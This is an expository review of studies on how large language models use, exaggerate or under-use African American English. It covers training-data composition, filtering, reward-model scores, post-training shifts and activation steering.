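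Speakers of African American English (AAE) don't use its distinctive grammatical features in every sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses 100 five-turn extracts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. A linguist checked them for five grammatical features of AAE and found habitual "be" in 14 of the 500 turns and negative concord in 12. Thirty-seven extracts contained none of the five features. A model that put one of these features in every line would be writing a caricature, even if each sentence were grammatical.

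### What the training text contains

Companies rarely publish the text they train on, but some large collections are open. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of 12 of them, using a classifier that estimates how likely a document is to be in African American English (AAE). The share of documents classified as AAE ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% in the general collections and was even lower in one limited to educational pages. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, it was about one document in 1,300.

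Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the Black share of the American population, which is nearly 14%. That is a demanding standard because AAE is mainly spoken, many of its speakers write in mainstream English, and much of the English on the web comes from outside the United States. A small share can also still be a lot of text. The collection with 0.18% has about 20.8 billion documents, so the classifier would label about 37 million of them as AAE.

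Much of the text the classifier labels as AAE isn't AAE, though. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those with the highest probabilities. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers.

Song lyrics are another source of distortion. Between 12% and 15% of the supposed AAE documents in C4, depending on the version, shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a minimum, because their collection of lyrics was incomplete and websites often change the spelling. However, eight tokens is short enough for an everyday phrase to match a song by accident, so the true share could also be lower. Lyrics are real AAE, but they are performances, and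 the model is trained on them without any indication that everyday speech is different.

The annotators also considered 51% of the C4 texts with features of AAE unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not look as if a person had written them. About 15% of the texts with AAE features therefore appeared to be by outsiders imitating the dialect, such as a company's post urging customers to "ball out by clicking the link below". These judgments are fallible, since annotators in an earlier study considered 21% of genuine AAE texts unnatural or probably not by a human.

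Developers then filter the text. C4 excludes any page containing a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. *Data Caricatures* reports that this removed 37% of the documents classed as AAE but less than 8% of all documents. Filtering also changed the mix of grammar. The null copula, the missing "be" in "he walking", was the most common AAE feature before filtering and far less common afterwards.

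Newer filters use models to score a page's language, toxicity or quality. Of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested on web text, 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE. But among different kinds of AAE, 11 of the 16 favoured transcripts of ordinary conversation over tweets and lyrics. The filters therefore don't explain why so much of the AAE in training text is performance; transcripts of conversation are rare on the web even before filtering.

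### Too little grammar and too much accent

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared text from three models with 272 interviews and about 110,000 tweets. Each model wrote 1,000 life stories as an African American man or woman from a particular city, and up to 187,500 tweets. Software counted seven grammatical features. The table covers three of them and shows how many sentences in every 10,000 contained each one.

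| | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Interviews: "ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Interviews: habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Tweets: negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Tweets: "ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Tweets: habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |

In the interviews, all three models underused negative concord and habitual "be", while Gemma and Llama overused "ain't". Those two seem to have learned the dialect's most famous word without the grammar around it. The tweets showed no single pattern. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people but rarely used habitual "be", while GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people.

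The counts for habitual "be" are less reliable than the software's reported accuracy suggests. Dunlap and McCoy report that their software was 99% accurate on this feature, but people use it in only 0.3% of interview sentences. A program that never found it would therefore be 99.7% accurate, and errors in 1% of sentences could outnumber the real cases. The figures for "ain't", which is easy to find, and for negative concord, which is much more common than habitual "be", are more reliable.

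Dunlap and McCoy looked for misuse by checking which subjects each feature appeared with. People used habitual "be" with "everybody" and "people", but no model did in the interviews. Gemma wrote "ain't" after "it" roughly eight times as often as people did. These patterns depart from normal usage but aren't necessarily grammatical errors. The software can't detect whether "he be walking" describes a habit, so it would count the phrase as a correct habitual "be" even if a model used it for a single walk this morning.

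The models' life stories were caricatures in content, and their grammar was weak. In a sample of ten stories per model, the researchers repeatedly found absent fathers, drug dealers on the corner, and basketball or the army as a way out, often in an uplifting tone. They did not count how often such stories came up in the real interviews, so it is unknown how much the models exaggerated.

Readers who know the dialect can also find models' AAE too strong. For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) had 228 Black Americans rate continuations of interviews and tweets without telling them which ones came from models. The annotators rated whether each text contained features of AAE on a scale from −2 to 2. The real interview continuations averaged 0.18 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 1.18. For tweets, the averages were −0.57 and 0.99. The annotators did not find most of the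 models' texts mocking, except for Llama 3's tweets, which averaged slightly on the "mocking" side.

GPT-4o-mini therefore wrote too little AAE by one measure and too much by another. This is partly because the prompts differed, since Sandoval and colleagues asked for the dialect and supplied genuine examples. It is also because readers respond to more than grammar, and a model can exaggerate the accent while leaving out the grammar. One continuation that an annotator found strongly mocking was full of spellings such as "tuh", "mah" and "dat", none of which are among Dunlap and McCoy's seven features. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), three models translated chatbot replies into AAE. Their most common changes imitated pronunciation, with more than three per turn at the strongest setting.

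### When should a model use the dialect?

Speakers don't always want a system to match their usage. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. They mostly preferred either mainstream English or a setting that let them choose. They liked mainstream English best for email, and were more willing to have a system adapt automatically to their own language in text messages.

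Finch and colleagues asked AAE speakers to judge chatbots that used AAE and chatbots that used standard English. The written AAE versions often did worse. Spoken versions did better when they had an African American voice and used the dialect lightly. The difference may come from the quality of the AAE, because the written versions relied so heavily on respelling. But a community can also have a norm about who uses its dialect, and a company's chatbot may break that norm even if its grammar is perfect.

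An assistant that answers an AAE speaker in mainstream English is not necessarily failing, but the case is different when a model completes the user's own message. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives the example of a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of six models favored the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room", even though the writer had already chosen the dialect.

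### Does text record the remarkable?

One general explanation for distorted norms is that people write about unusual behaviour and leave ordinary behaviour unmentioned. This would explain why models are more accurate about kissing and flirting than about reading a newspaper. The AAE collections support a related idea, that publishers print performances and few people transcribe everyday conversations.

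A surplus of performed dialect in the training text should make models overdo the dialect, but in the interviews they mostly underused its grammar. The large amount of mainstream English in the training text probably has the opposite effect. If so, exaggeration and compression come from different parts of that text and can appear in the same paragraph of a model's output.

Researchers could test how much lyrics contribute by counting the same features in songs, tweets and interviews, then checking which of the three a model's life stories resemble most. For everyday norms, they could use OLMo, a model whose training text is public. If the explanation is right, OLMo should rank societies most accurately on the behaviours whose national differences its training text mentions most often. None of these studies has made that comparison.

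### Do outsiders write the portrait?

Another explanation is that outsiders write much of the text about a group. Wang and colleagues suggested that this is why personas can sound like outsiders' imitations. *Data Caricatures* adds evidence that the training text contains imitations of AAE. These imitations make up about 15% of the texts with AAE features, but they may have more influence than their number suggests. An advertisement with three features in one sentence gives a model a clearer example of AAE than an interview in which five turns go by without any.

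This is still a correlation between the training text and the model's output. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical small models with and without the imitations. If the model trained without the imitations produced fewer respellings such as "dat" and "tuh", outsiders' writing would be at least part of the cause.

### Does post-training favour one agreeable answer?

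During post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that learns from human judgments to score replies. A reward model that gave African American English (AAE) lower scores would teach the assistant to avoid it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models. When software translated existing test items into AAE, the models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often, and all 17 gave the AAE versions lower scores on average.

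The results were quite different for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of genuine AAE texts and human translations into mainstream English, six reward models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the AAE original and two showed no clear preference. Speakers had rated the translation software's output as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have been penalising its awkwardness. The test on human-written pairs also had a weakness, because the reward models scored each text as a reply to an empty prompt, and developers don't use reward models that way. The study gives some reason to suspect that post-training is a source of distortion, but not to conclude that it teaches models to disfavour AAE in general.

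The most direct evidence on norms comes from comparing models before and after post-training. Borah and colleagues made this comparison with their PACT scenes, in which a model chooses between a local norm and a personal preference. Llama moved strongly towards personal preference after post-training, and Qwen moved slightly in the same direction. DeepSeek, OLMo and especially Mistral moved towards the norm.

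The models moved in different directions, although we might expect them to move the same way if post-training simply favoured the most agreeable answer. Perhaps this is because "agreeable" can mean respecting the host or respecting the guest's wishes. Borah and colleagues point out that Meta describes Llama's post-training as aiming at helpfulness and safety, which might lead the model to treat a stated preference as a goal. They call this explanation correlational because the developers don't publish the details needed to test it. They also cite earlier research in which the effect of post-training on cultural behaviour depended on the model and the data.

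The comparison shows which way the answers moved, not how much they varied. A model's answers could shift towards personal preference and still become more uniform. To find out whether post-training reduces the variety a model shows within a community, researchers would need to collect many answers from the same model before and after post-training, and compare the spread of each set with the spread of people's answers. De Timmerman and colleagues found that 50 attempts at the same reply shared most of their wording, but they tested only assistants that had already been post-trained, so post-training may or may not be the cause.

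### Missing knowledge, or knowledge left unused?

If a model never learned a rule, it needs better training text, but if it knows the rule and doesn't apply it, a better prompt may be enough. De Timmerman and colleagues' study suggests that models have some knowledge of AAE that they don't use. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each AAE feature appeared in an interview extract. When the model reasoned first and wrote its own instructions for the task, it scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

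The researchers then asked for the next turn of each conversation without mentioning any dialect. A classifier found at least one of the five features in 5.0% of Gemini's turns when Gemini reasoned first and 7.1% when it didn't. Reasoning made Gemini much better at recognising the dialect, but didn't make it more likely to write it. The figure was 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and 14% for the real speakers. Because there were only 100 real turns, the true figure for speakers could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

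But recognition is easier than writing. A student can spot the subjunctive in a French text and still not know when to use it. Some versions of the test also included a definition and an example in the prompt, so the model could succeed by applying what it had just read.

Changing a model's internal activity is a stronger test. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calculates the average difference between a model's internal states when it reads AAE and when it reads the same content in standard English. It then adds this difference to a few of the model's layers while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. The weights, which store what the model learned in training, stay the same.

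Before steering, the six models chose the AAE continuation of an AAE beginning 30–44% of the time. Steering raised this by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for additional training on matching examples. Steering changed their choices by less than 3 points after a standard English beginning, so it didn't simply push them towards AAE everywhere. Three native speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered texts without knowing which were which. They judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered text in 10%. They flagged 5% of the steered texts as exaggerated, compared with 35% of the unsteered ones.

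These results suggest that the models had learned more about AAE than they normally used, and that exaggeration isn't a sign of knowing a dialect too well. But even with steering, the models chose the AAE continuation only 50–66% of the time, where chance is 50%. Gemma 3's gain is also uncertain, because without steering it scored 43% here but 63% in another part of the study.

Prompts can also draw out what a model knows. Sandoval and colleagues found that models given no examples sometimes refused to write AAE or went off topic, and that excerpts from real interviews worked best. In Dunlap and McCoy's study, GPT-4o-mini used negative concord in 23 of every 10,000 sentences in interviews and 205 of every 10,000 in tweets. The printed interview prompt mentions the speaker's race and city but doesn't ask for AAE, whereas the tweet prompt does. The model could evidently produce the construction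 but rarely did so for an African American speaker when the prompt didn't name the dialect, although the change of genre may also have contributed to the difference.

Missing knowledge seems the better explanation for distorted differences between societies, since prompts in local languages made models' answers more varied but not much more accurate. With taarof, the explanation may depend on the model. Persian prompts elicited the ritual from the larger models, while Llama 3 8B gained much more from fine-tuning, which suggests that it had less knowledge of the ritual beforehand.

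Some fairly simple experiments could separate the two explanations:

- **Test the rule without asking about it.** Researchers could measure how likely a model finds "he be walking to school every day" and "he be walking to school right now", using "he walking to school" with the same endings as a comparison. A model that knows habitual "be" should find the second sentence odd, whether or not it would ever write the first.
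- **Give examples of one rule and look for another.** If examples containing only habitual "be" also brought negative concord up to speakers' own rate, the model must have known negative concord already, because the prompt didn't teach it.
- **Check what the prompt supplies.** A model could receive Algerians' real ratings of ten scenes and then estimate their ratings of others. If an ordinary statistical model with the same ten ratings did just as well, the improvement would come from the ratings. Only an improvement beyond that would point to knowledge of Algeria that the country's name had failed to bring out.
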